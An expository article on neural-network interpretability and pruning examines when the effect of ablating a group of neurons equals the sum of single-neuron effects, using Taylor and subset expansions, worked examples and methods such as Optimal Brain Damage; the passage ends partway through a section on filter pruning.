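# Neuron independence as a greedy approximation: estimating the effect of a group of neurons by adding up single-neuron effects

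## Choosing a group of neurons by adding up single effects

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. Engineers prune networks by deleting the neurons that matter least, so that the network runs faster and takes less memory. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, try to trace a given behaviour to the neurons that produce it, which is called attribution. Both tasks require choosing a group of neurons, and there are far too many possible groups to test each one. Many methods therefore score each neuron alone and assume that the effects add up, so that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' scores. Choosing a group then only requires sorting the neurons by score.

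### Neurons, ablations and effects

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its neurons sit in layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP multiplies its input vector by a table of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second table of weights. Each number that enters the second table is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. The neuron contributes its activation times one row of the second table to the layer's output. Newer models add another multiplication, called a gate, before the second table. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) both define a neuron as the value that enters the second table, after any gating. In the convolutional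 networks that process images, the corresponding unit is a filter, which outputs a map of values instead of a single number.

Ablating a neuron means removing its contribution while the rest of the network runs as usual. The simplest way is to set its activation to zero. Researchers also replace the activation with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. A neuron's effect is specific to the kind of ablation used, and the choice can determine the result. Yavuz picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using a set of questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%. Giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly vary between questions.

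One also has to choose how to measure an ablation's effect. Pruning work mostly uses the loss, the error that training minimises. Attribution work often uses the logit margin, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The KL divergence compares the model's next-token distribution before the ablation, p, with the distribution after it, q. It is the sum over all tokens of p · log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

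The group effect of a set of neurons S, written Δ(S), is the change in the chosen measure from ablating all the neurons in S together, with damage counted as positive. The single effect of neuron i, written Δ(i), is the change from ablating i alone. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defined the relevance of a unit in the same way, as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it.

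*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Each is in a different layer, and the six layers have 14,336 neurons each, or 86,016 in total. On 8,000 sampled prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

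Shilov and colleagues found this group indirectly, by recording which neurons score highly on the same prompts in a set of ten million. To find six such neurons from their effects instead, the attribution task is to find the group with the largest Δ(S) among all groups of k = 6 neurons. Pruning is the opposite task of finding the k neurons with the smallest Δ(S).

### The number of groups

The number of ways to choose 6 neurons from 86,016 is

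(86,016 × 86,015 × 86,014 × 86,013 × 86,012 × 86,011) / 720 ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶.

At a million groups a second, much faster than anyone can test them on a model of this size, the search would take about 18 trillion years. The search is even larger if the size of the group isn't fixed, because each neuron can then be in or out, which makes 2ⁿ possible groups for n neurons. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) put the count for VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,224 feature maps, at 2⁴²²⁴, a number with 1,272 digits.

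A faster exact method is also unlikely. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) studies a closely related problem, choosing the k neurons whose activations carry the most information about a label such as a word's part of speech. Finding the best subset for that problem is NP-hard, so the running time of every known exact algorithm grows explosively in the worst case. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the usual approach to the same problem, which is to score each neuron individually and keep the k with the highest scores.

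Exhaustive search works on very small sets. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. But the 12 neurons have to be chosen before the search, and he chose them by their single-neuron scores. He notes that this may miss neurons that matter only in combination.

### The independence assumption

The assumption that makes the search easy is a single equation:

Δ(S) = Σ Δ(i), summing over all neurons i in S.

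The right-hand side is the additive estimate of the group effect. A full description of how n neurons respond to ablation would need one number for each of the 2ⁿ groups. If the equation holds, n numbers are enough. Whatever the additive estimate misses is the interaction. For a pair of neurons it is

Δ(i,j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j).

If ablating one neuron raises the loss by 0.2, ablating another raises it by 0.3, and ablating both raises it by 0.9, the additive estimate is 0.5 and the interaction is the remaining 0.4.

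"Independence" here means that the neurons' effects add, which is different from statistical independence of their activations. Two neurons may be active on exactly the same inputs and still have effects that add, for instance when each raises the same logit by a fixed amount. Neurons with uncorrelated activations may also interact strongly, in which case their effects don't add.

If the equation holds, ranking neurons by their single effects finds the best group. For pruning, let T be the k neurons with the lowest single effects, and let S be any other group of k neurons. Since S and T have the same size but differ, S contains some neuron j that is not in T, and T contains some neuron i that is not in S. Every neuron in T has a single effect no higher than that of any neuron outside T, so Δ(i) ≤ Δ(j). Because effects add, replacing j with i in S changes the group effect by Δ(i) − Δ(j), which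 is zero or negative. The new group also shares one more member with T. At most k such replacements turn S into T without ever increasing the group effect, so Δ(T) ≤ Δ(S). For attribution, the same proof works with the k highest single effects and the inequalities reversed.

The proof uses additivity only in the exchange step, where exchanging neurons i and j changes the total by Δ(i) − Δ(j) whatever else is in the group. That step fails if the effect of i depends on which other neurons are in the group. But the proof still works if, among groups of k neurons, the true effect always increases with the additive estimate, for example if it is always four fifths of it. Each exchange then still moves the true effect in the right direction, so the ranking picks the right group even if the sum gives the wrong size for its effect.

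The equation implies that the best group of seven neurons is the best group of six plus the next neuron on the list, so one ranking works for every group size. It also implies that the six neurons whose removal does the most damage are the same six that preserve the most when all others are removed, because the damage from removing everything except S is a fixed total minus Δ(S). Without additivity, one has to check the two properties separately, as Shilov and colleagues did. When they kept only their six neurons in the six layers, plus four that rank high on a large share of all prompts, the median KL divergence was just 0.053.

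### What each search costs

Stepwise greedy selection falls between exhaustive search and a single ranking. It picks the best single neuron, scores all the others again with that one ablated, picks the best of them, and so on. Picking six neurons out of 86,016 this way takes 86,016 + 86,015 + … + 86,011 = 516,081 evaluations, where one evaluation is a run of the model over a fixed batch of inputs with some set of neurons ablated.

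| Procedure | What one has to run | Cost for 6 of 86,016 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Every group of six | About 5.6 × 10²⁶ evaluations |
| Stepwise greedy selection | Every remaining neuron, in six rounds | About 516,000 evaluations |
| One-shot ranking, measured effects | Each neuron once, alone | 86,016 evaluations |
| One-shot ranking, gradient estimates | No ablations | One forward and one backward pass per batch |

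At ten evaluations a second, the measured ranking takes about two and a half hours and the stepwise search takes about fourteen hours. That gap may not matter much for a small group, but pruning often removes a large share of a network. The stepwise search would need about 2.8 billion evaluations to delete half of the 86,016 neurons one at a time, while the ranking would still need 86,016.

The last row of the table depends on gradients. The gradient of a measure with respect to an activation is a slope: how fast the measure changes if one nudges that activation and holds the other neurons in place. Multiply the slope by the distance the activation has to travel, all the way to zero for a zero ablation, and the product estimates the single effect. With aᵢ for the activation and L for the loss,

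Δ(i) ≈ −aᵢ · ∂L/∂aᵢ.

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slopes for all neurons in one backward pass through the network. Mozer and Smolensky already used this shortcut. They gave each unit an imaginary coefficient, 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is absent, and used the slope of the error at 1 to estimate how much the error would change if the coefficient dropped to 0.

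Some experiments are feasible only because of this saving. Shilov and colleagues built their groups from about 430,000 neurons in 30 layers, using ten million prompts. Measuring each neuron's effect on every prompt would have taken about 4 × 10¹² runs of the model, whereas estimating the effects with gradients took one forward and one backward pass per prompt. In his experiments on two-step questions, Yavuz combined the two methods. He ranked all candidates by gradient, then measured real ablations or replacements for only the top 300.

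A slope gives the exact answer only where the measure follows a straight line. The second derivative records how the slope itself changes, and two kinds of it matter here. The slope for neuron i may change as i's own activation moves, which spoils the estimate of the single effect. It may also change as the activation of a different neuron j moves; the second derivative that describes this is a cross term. Write dᵢ for the distance that neuron i travels, gᵢ for its slope and Hᵢⱼ for the second derivatives. Then, to second order,

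Δ(S) ≈ Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢdᵢ² + Σ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs in S. The first two sums consist of contributions from single neurons, so they fit the independence assumption. The cross terms do not, and each one approximates the interaction of its pair. Among 86,016 neurons there are 3.7 billion pairs.

More accurate single-neuron scores reduce the error in each neuron's estimated effect, but not the error from adding those effects together. For example, suppose a measure is the product of two activations, both equal to 1. Zeroing either neuron lowers the measure by 1, and so does zeroing both. The gradient estimate gets each single effect exactly right, but their sum is 2, twice the effect of zeroing both.

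The KL divergence is awkward to use with gradient estimates. It is zero for the intact model and can't be negative, so the intact model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. A gradient estimate would therefore give every neuron a score of zero. The first terms that can be nonzero are the second derivatives, including the cross terms between neurons. Shilov and colleagues take gradients of the log-probability of the model's top next token and use the KL divergence for the ablation tests.

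### Two procedures called greedy

Computer scientists call an algorithm greedy when it makes the choice that looks best at each step and never reverses it. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, applied the word to this shortcut. They call pruning "greedy first-order search" when it evaluates each parameter individually, "assuming independence of parameters". Their definition does not mention gradients, so "first-order" seems to mean one parameter at a time, though it fits the gradient estimate equally well.

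The literature uses "greedy" for two procedures. The first, one-shot ranking, scores every neuron once on the intact network and takes the k highest or lowest. Arora and colleagues use the word in this sense when they build a circuit by "greedily taking the k highest-attribution nodes". *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) ranks neurons in the same way, but from measured effects. It ablates each neuron with all others intact, records the accuracy, and takes the top n.

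Stepwise selection recomputes the scores after every choice. Mozer and Smolensky removed the least relevant unit, retrained the network and repeated the process. The "greedy backward elimination" in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) repeatedly removes the component whose ablation raises the loss least, and stops when even the least harmful removal would exceed a set limit. The components in that paper are directions in weight space, not neurons. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) use "greedy" both for selection that scores neurons once and for stepwise selection. Their "Greedy oracle" is a stepwise search, while their practical method falls between the two, removing neurons in batches and recomputing the scores between batches.

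If effects add, one-shot ranking and stepwise selection return the same group. When neurons interact, the two procedures fail in different cases. Suppose A and B are duplicates, so that ablating either one alone has no effect but ablating both has an effect of 10, while C has an effect of 1 and D an effect of 2 regardless of which other neurons are ablated. If the goal is to prune two neurons with the smallest effect, one-shot ranking picks A and B, with a predicted effect of 0 and an actual effect of 10. Stepwise selection removes A first. Removing B would then add 10, so it removes C instead, for a total effect of 1, the smallest possible for any pair.

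For attribution, stepwise selection loses its advantage over one-shot ranking. Neurons A and B have the largest joint effect of any pair, but each scores 0 on the intact network, so one-shot ranking picks C and D. Stepwise selection picks the same pair because neither A nor B has the highest score in any round. Re-scoring corrects for an interaction only after one of the neurons involved is in the group.

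Shilov and colleagues found a similar case when they compared 14 settings of the parameter that controls how finely their algorithm splits neurons into groups. They checked all 16,384 subsets of these settings to see which covered the most prompts. The best single setting, 256, covered 5.74% of prompts, while the best pair, 128 and 512, covered 8.13%. A stepwise search that started with 256 and kept it could not have found this pair.

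## What the sum leaves out when neurons interact

Ablating a neuron usually changes its activation by a large amount, which also changes how sensitive the output is to other neurons. Single-neuron effects don't include these changes because each effect is measured with all the other neurons intact. A Taylor series, which rebuilds a function from its derivatives at one point, separates the part of a group's effect that adds up across neurons from the part that doesn't.

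### The Taylor series of a joint ablation

The second-order formula for Δ(S) given earlier is the start of this series, whose later terms contain third and higher derivatives. Up to second order, the sum of single-neuron effects includes the first-order part, Σ gᵢdᵢ, and the diagonal terms, ½ Σ Hᵢᵢdᵢ². The only second-order terms it leaves out are the cross terms Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ, which come from the off-diagonal entries of the matrix of second derivatives. A group of k neurons has k(k − 1)/2 cross terms, one for each pair, so a group of 6 has 15, a group of 100 has 4,950, and half of the 86,016 neurons in the earlier example have about 925 million.

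Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wrote out this expansion for weights and dropped the cross terms to make the calculation feasible. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, justifies the simple ranking by proving that, without cross terms, the k lowest-scoring neurons minimise the second-order estimate of the group effect. But the dropped terms can be large in total. In blocks of 32 neurons from a small image classifier, Asiaee found that the off-diagonal entries had a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) 0.849 times that of the whole second-derivative matrix. Because each block has 992 off-diagonal entries and only 32 diagonal ones, a typical off-diagonal entry needs to be only about 29% as large as a typical diagonal one to produce this ratio.

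All the derivatives in the series come from the intact network, and an ablation can carry an activation far from there. For a pair of neurons there is an exact formula. Their interaction is the effect of ablating i after j has gone, minus the effect of ablating i while j is still in place. To get either effect, one adds up the slope for i along i's path from its intact value to its ablated one. The slope differs between the two cases because j has moved, and adding up the second derivative along j's path gives the difference. Hence

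Δ(i,j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j) = dᵢdⱼ · H̄ᵢⱼ,

where H̄ᵢⱼ is the average of the second derivative over the rectangle of values between the intact and the ablated activations. The cross term in the Taylor series uses the value at one corner of that rectangle. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a formula of this kind for the interaction between one component of a language model and everything that bypasses it, and Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives one for components in two different layers. It follows that a pair's interaction is never larger than the product of the two distances and the largest second derivative in the rectangle.

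### The exact expansion over all subsets

For groups of any size, the exact alternative to the Taylor series gives every subset T of the group its own interaction term, I(T). For one neuron, I(i) is the single effect. For a pair, it is the interaction defined earlier. For three neurons it is

I(i,j,l) = Δ(i,j,l) − Δ(i,j) − Δ(i,l) − Δ(j,l) + Δ(i) + Δ(j) + Δ(l),

which is whatever remains of the joint effect after one subtracts the three single effects and the three pair interactions. The general rule adds and subtracts in turn, according to the number of neurons |T| in the subset:

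I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Δ(R), summing over all subsets R of T.

The group effect is then the sum of these terms over all non-empty subsets of S:

Δ(S) = Σ I(T).

We can check this by counting how often Δ(R) occurs on the right, for any subset R smaller than S. It occurs once for every T that contains R and lies within S, with a plus sign if T has an even number of neurons outside R and a minus sign if it has an odd number. There are as many even selections as odd ones, so the Δ(R) terms cancel. Δ(S) occurs only once, when T is S, so it remains. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the equation for groups of components in a language model. Game theorists use the same expansion to divide a payoff among coalitions of players, and *GRALIS* (2026) presents it under its usual name, the Möbius transform.

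The expansion saves no work, because calculating its terms requires the effect of every non-empty subset of the neurons. Six neurons have 63 such subsets and 63 terms: 6 single effects, 15 pair terms, 20 triple terms, 15 terms for groups of four, 6 for groups of five and 1 for all six. The independence assumption keeps the 6 single effects and sets the other 57 terms to zero.

The two expansions sort the same quantity in different ways. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) groups the terms of a network's Taylor series by the input variables they contain, and the same grouping works for neurons. A term that contains only dᵢ, to any power, belongs to the single effect of i. Terms that contain both dᵢ and dⱼ but no other neuron, such as the cross term and dᵢ²dⱼ, belong to I(i,j). The cross term is therefore only the lowest-order part of a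 pair's interaction. Terms that contain three or more different neurons belong to larger subsets.

The expansion also gives the effect of ablating neuron i after a set C of other neurons has been ablated. This effect is i's single-neuron effect plus I(T) for every set T made up of i and one or more members of C. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) states this formula for the features of an input. After five neurons have been ablated, the effect of ablating a sixth is a sum of 32 terms, one of which is its score on the intact network.

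Measuring every pair of neurons can also miss part of a group's effect. Let three neurons a, b and c each have activation 1, and let the output be the smaller of 1 and a + b + c. Any one of them is enough to keep the output at 1, so every single effect, pair effect and pair interaction is 0. Yet ablating all three lowers the output by 1. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), in *Influence decompositions for neural network attribution*, similarly point out that perturbing only a few input variables at a time leaves some important properties of a network hidden.

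### Where interactions come from

In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Two neurons in the same MLP contribute to this total in parallel, so their outputs add. If every later step were linear, their effects on the logits would add too.

The later steps are not linear. A later neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of what earlier neurons wrote. Suppose that function is a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, and that the later neuron receives a + b − 1 with a = b = 1. Its output is 1, and ablating either earlier neuron lowers it to 0, as does ablating both. The two neurons interact although neither affects the other's activation. Normalisation also makes neurons interact. It divides the residual stream by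 its overall size, so removing one neuron's output changes how strongly every other neuron's output counts.

Interactions also come from the measure itself, even when the neurons' outputs simply add. Suppose a model chooses the correct one of two tokens with a logit margin of 4, and two neurons contribute 2 each. Zeroing either neuron lowers the margin by 2, and zeroing both lowers it by 4, so the effects on the margin add exactly. The effects on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token, do not. Zeroing one neuron raises the loss by 0.109, and zeroing both raises it by 0.675, about three times the sum of the single effects. Similarly, zeroing one neuron lowers the probability of the correct token by 0.101, and zeroing both lowers it by 0.482. The joint effects are larger than the sums because the loss and the probability both change more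 steeply once the first ablation has shrunk the margin.

The same problem arises in statistical models of risk. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) explains that a treatment that shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount still changes some patients' risk more than others', because the conversion from log-odds to risk is curved. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, notes that two variables can interact on the probability scale even when their interaction coefficient in the logistic model is zero. A claim that neurons interact is therefore incomplete without the measure used. One remedy is to measure effects on the logit margin instead of the loss, which removes the curvature of the loss and keeps only the interactions that arise inside the network.

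Neurons in different layers can interact even if everything is linear, because one may feed the other. Suppose neuron i passes a value of 1 to neuron j, which passes it on to the output. Ablating either neuron lowers the output by 1, and so does ablating both, but the single effects add up to 2. Khemais works out a larger version, in which an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, is followed by the MLP of the same layer. Removing the head's output changes the MLP's input and therefore the MLP's output. The head's single effect includes this second change, which cannot happen if the MLP is removed too. To a first approximation, the change is the MLP's slope times the head's output, and the error grows at most with the square of the head's output.

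### Three small examples

Interactions can make the sum too large or too small, and sometimes reverse the ranking. Three examples are simple enough to work out by hand.

In the first example, three neurons contribute 2, −2 and 1 to an output whose target is 1, and the loss is the squared error. The first two contributions cancel, so the intact output is 1 and the loss is 0. Removing the first neuron changes the output to −1 and the loss to 4. Removing only the second gives an output of 3 and a loss of 4, and removing only the third gives an output of 0 and a loss of 1.

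In the second example, two neurons are redundant. The output is min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1, and any drop in the output counts as damage. Either neuron alone keeps the output at 1.

In the third, two neurons are needed together. The output is the product a · b, again with a = b = 1, as in the earlier example that tested the gradient estimate. The gates in newer language models multiply values this way.

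| Neurons ablated | Sum of gradient estimates | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling: 2 and −2 | 0 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Cancelling: 2 and 1 | 0 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 9 | +4 |
| Cancelling: −2 and 1 | 0 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Redundant: a and b | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Jointly needed: a and b | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | −1 |

Someone who wants to delete two of the three cancelling neurons and ranks them by single effect would choose the third neuron first, then either of the other two, which tie. The combined effect is 9 or 1, depending on which of the tied neurons they choose. Deleting the neurons that contribute 2 and −2 has no combined effect, but the ranking puts that pair last because their single effects are the largest. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) builds a pruning method around groups of this kind, but for weights instead of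 neurons.

The loss in this example is quadratic, so its Taylor series stops at second order and the cross terms give the interactions exactly. Each cross term is twice the product of two neurons' contributions, giving −8, 4 and −4. The first-order terms are zero because the intact output equals its target, where the squared error has zero gradient. A gradient estimate therefore scores every neuron 0 and cannot rank them.

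Ablating more neurons can also do less damage, whereas a sum of positive single effects always grows as more are added. Removing the neurons that contribute 2 and 1 causes a drop of 9, while removing all three causes a drop of only 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, an early language model, where ablating 26 attention heads lowered the logit margin by 4.75 and ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68.

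The Taylor series fails completely for the redundant pair. The intact value of a + b is 2, and the output stays at 1 for all nearby values, so every derivative there is zero, including the cross term, and adding more orders to the series would not help. The interaction of +1 comes from a bend in the function where a + b equals 1, halfway along the path of the joint ablation. A smoother function than min(1, a + b) would have tiny derivatives at the intact network instead of zero ones, but its second derivative there may still be almost useless for predicting the effect of removing both neurons. The exact formula for a pair accounts for the bend because it averages over the whole rectangle. Real models also contain redundant groups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports eleven attention heads in GPT-2 small with a joint effect of 1.30 and single effects that sum to 0.67.

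For the jointly needed pair, the sum is instead too large, because it gives each neuron full credit for an output that requires both. The overestimate grows with the size of the group. If the output is the product of k activations, all equal to 1, each single-neuron effect is 1 and the sum is k, but the joint effect is still 1.

### How weak correlations build up

The interactions in these examples are as large as the single effects. Much weaker interactions can matter more in a large group, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size.

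Suppose the output is a sum of contributions from many neurons, and that the intact output is correct on every input. Over the inputs, each contribution varies around zero with variance σ², and any two contributions have correlation ρ. Ablating one neuron shifts the output by that neuron's contribution, so the average squared error rises by σ². Ablating k neurons shifts the output by the sum of their contributions, and the average square of that sum is

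kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = kσ² · (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The additive estimate for k neurons is kσ², so the true effect is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as large. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the true effect of two neurons is 1.1 times the estimate, a difference that would be easy to dismiss as noise. For 101 neurons, the true effect is 11 times the estimate, because the single effects contribute 101σ² and the 5,050 pairs contribute 0.2σ² each, or 1,010σ² in total. A correlation of 0.01 produces the same factor of 11 in a group of 1,001 neurons.

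Negative correlations make the group's effect smaller than the sum of its single-neuron effects. A group of 101 neurons with an average correlation of −0.01 has a factor of zero, so the contributions always add up to zero and deleting the whole group would change nothing. The contributions cancel as in the earlier example, but the cancellation is spread over so many neurons that no single pair would look unusual.

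Assuming that the intact output is correct does not affect the interactions. If the output has some error, each neuron's effect gains an extra term for how its contribution aligns with that error, and these terms add up across neurons. Replacing each activation with its average removes only the variation around that average, so in that case the contributions do not have to vary around zero.

### Errors in size and errors in ranking

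The additive estimate in this example is off by a factor of 11, but the choice of neurons is unaffected. The factor is the same for every group of 101, so the group with the smallest estimate also has the smallest effect. The example therefore meets the weaker condition given earlier, that among groups of equal size the true effect should rise with the estimate. The groups of 12 neurons that Yavuz tested come close to meeting it, since scaling the sum by about 0.8 accounts for 84% to 90% of the variation in the effects of their subsets.

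Choosing neurons by their single effects goes wrong when some groups interact more than others. Suppose we must delete a total of 101 neurons from two blocks of 101 each. In block A, each contribution has variance 1 and any two have correlation 0.1. In block B, each contribution has variance 2 and is uncorrelated with every other contribution in either block. Every single effect is lower in block A, so we would delete that block, with an estimated effect of 101 and a true effect of 1,111. Deleting block B instead would have an effect of 202. The smallest possible effect is 199, from deleting five or six neurons from block A and the rest from block B.

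Suppose the total interaction of every group of k neurons lies between −ε and ε. The group that the ranking picks then has a true effect of at most its additive estimate plus ε. That estimate is no higher than the best group's estimate, which is at most the best group's true effect plus ε. The picked group's true effect is therefore at most 2ε larger than the best group's. This bound is reassuring only if ε is small compared with the differences between groups, and it is pessimistic when the estimates for all groups err in the same direction, as with equal correlations.

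An error in the size of the estimated damage matters when the number of neurons to delete is not fixed in advance. Someone who deletes neurons until the estimated damage reaches a limit may stop far too late, even if they delete them in a good order. With variance 1, a correlation of 0.1 and a limit of 101, the additive estimate permits 101 deletions, but the true damage passes the limit at the 28th.

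### When the sum is safe

One safe case is a small total perturbation. Lin, Hussien and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR-Pruner*, give a bound that does not depend on a Taylor series. They assign each neuron u a number bᵤ for the size of the disturbance that its removal causes, and assume that any two neurons u and v interact by at most λbᵤbᵥ, whichever others have already gone. Now remove the neurons of a group one at a time. The effect of each removal differs from that neuron's single effect only by its interactions with those removed before it. Adding these differences up counts every pair once, so the group effect differs from the additive estimate by at most

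λ Σ bᵤbᵥ, summing over pairs, which is at most (λ/2)(Σ bᵤ)².

The bound depends on the total disturbance, which means many small removals can be as risky as a few large ones. Lin and colleagues do not estimate λ or the disturbances, so the bound describes how the error grows but does not show that any particular deletion is safe.

Halving every perturbation cuts the bound to a quarter but the first-order part of the group effect only to a half. The sum therefore becomes more accurate relative to the effect, provided there is a first-order part. The cancelling example has none. Moving each of its activations only a tenth of the way to zero gives single effects of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01 and pair effects of 0, 0.09 and 0.01. These are a hundred times smaller than when the activations are set to zero, but the ranking is just as wrong. The KL divergence also has no first-order part, because its gradient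 at the intact model is always zero. Small perturbations therefore make its interactions small in absolute terms, but not relative to the single effects.

The kind of ablation also matters because it determines how much each activation changes. Replacing an activation with its value on a similar input usually changes it less than setting it to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found very little interaction in tasks where the two prompts were nearly the same, for example where one word changed from singular to plural.

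The sum is also safe when the contributions are uncorrelated and the measure is a squared error, since the factor 1 + (k − 1)ρ is then 1. Pruning work often makes a similar assumption about weights. According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), removing several weights in one step assumes that the correlations between them are negligible. If a network has many outputs, the directions of the neurons' output weights also matter. Asiaee shows that when the logits depend linearly on the neurons and the measure is the squared change in the logits, the cross terms vanish if the neurons' output weights are at right angles.

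Adding up single-neuron effects can still give a good estimate when the cross terms are not zero, provided they differ in sign and largely cancel. For example, 5,050 cross terms of equal size add up to 5,050 times one term if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 71 times one term (the square root of 5,050) if their signs are random and independent. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes the interactions between pairs of important neurons in two language models as noisy rather than coherent, which is the case where they largely cancel.

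Finally, the sum is exact if the measure is a linear function of what the neurons write and neither neuron feeds the other. The measure can also be nonlinear in each activation, as long as the slope for one neuron does not depend on another, because the single-neuron effects already include that nonlinearity. Some artificial networks are nearly additive by design. Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformers, stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network was below 0.00001 on every pair of inputs. Researchers use these compiled networks to test methods for finding important components, so a method that relies on additivity may do better on the tests than it would on a trained model.

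## Pruning methods that add single scores, and how they are justified

Pruning researchers have stated the independence assumption openly since 1989, when Le Cun and colleagues presented Optimal Brain Damage. Most structured pruning methods, which remove whole neurons or filters instead of single weights, still score each unit separately. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ignores the off-diagonal terms. The common reasons for trusting such scores are that each removal is small, only a few units are removed at a time, the scores agree with measured effects, and further training repairs the damage. None of these reasons shows that effects add, although removing a few units at a time makes additivity matter less.

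### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues deleted individual weights from a network that reads handwritten digits. They defined a parameter's saliency as the change in training error caused by deleting it. They judged it too laborious to delete each parameter in turn and rerun the network, so they estimated saliency with a Taylor series instead. A network with 2,600 parameters has about 6.5 million second derivatives, too many to compute the series in full, so they simplified it with three assumptions.

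The diagonal assumption is that the change in error from deleting several parameters "is the sum of the δE's caused by deleting each parameter individually", where δE means a change in error. This is the independence assumption applied to weights, and it removes every cross term. The extremal assumption is that training has converged to a local minimum of the error, where all first derivatives are zero. The quadratic assumption is that terms beyond second order are negligible. What remains is

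δE ≈ ½ Σ hₖₖuₖ²,

where uₖ is the value of a deleted parameter and hₖₖ is the second derivative of the error with respect to it. The saliency of parameter k is its own term in this sum, hₖₖuₖ²/2. A large weight can therefore have a low saliency if the error hardly curves in its direction, whereas the older practice of deleting the smallest weights would keep it. No saliency is negative, because the error can't curve downwards at a minimum.

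Computing the diagonal second derivatives takes about as much work as computing the gradient. In this network, 2,578 free parameters control about 100,000 connections, an average of 39 each. Le Cun and colleagues obtain hₖₖ for a parameter by adding up the second derivatives for the connections it controls. The exact value would also include the cross derivatives between those connections, so their method assumes that effects add even among connections that share a parameter.

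The procedure is to train the network, compute the saliencies, set some of the lowest-scoring parameters to zero, and train again, repeating as often as desired. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest parameters first, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same chart. After retraining, performance on both the training and test data stayed almost the same with up to 1,500 parameters deleted, about 60% of the total.

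Le Cun and colleagues also compared the actual error with the error predicted by adding up the saliencies of the deleted parameters, and found good agreement up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that point the actual error was higher than predicted. They attributed this to the off-diagonal terms, which grow disproportionately as more parameters are deleted, and to the higher-order terms, which grow once the deletions reach larger parameters. Going from 800 to 1,500 deletions multiplies the number of deleted parameters by 1.9, but it multiplies the number of pairs among them, and so the number of off-diagonal terms, by 3.5.

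The agreement over the first 800 deletions is weaker evidence than it seems. The parameters with the lowest saliencies were deleted first, so the predicted change was small, and the chart shows total error on a logarithmic scale, where a large relative mistake in a small change is hard to see. Still, the chart compares the sum of the scores with the joint effect, which many later papers don't do. Optimal Brain Surgeon, a later method, dropped the diagonal assumption by keeping the off-diagonal terms.

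### Squared loss changes for whole filters

Deleting scattered weights often speeds up a network only with special software, because the weight tables stay the same size. Removing whole filters makes the tables smaller. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) define a filter's importance as the squared change in loss from removing it, Δ(i)². They square the change because removing some filters lowers the loss, which the extremal assumption rules out. A filter whose removal lowers the loss by 0.3 is then as important as one whose removal raises it by 0.3.

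Squared changes don't add up even when the changes themselves do. If the effects of those two filters add, removing both leaves the loss unchanged, but their scores sum to 0.18. Under additivity, ranking by squared change finds the group with the smallest guaranteed limit on how far the loss can move in either direction, since the joint change can't exceed the sum of the absolute single changes. It doesn't find the group with the lowest loss, because the filters whose removal helps most have large squared changes and are kept. Molchanov and colleagues report that squared changes gave them better accuracy than signed ones.

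To avoid testing every filter, they estimate the change from a Taylor series. For one parameter with value w and gradient g, the first-order score is (gw)², which needs nothing beyond the gradients that training already computes. Their second-order formula for parameter m is

(gₘwₘ − ½ Σ wₘHₘⱼwⱼ)², summing over all parameters j.

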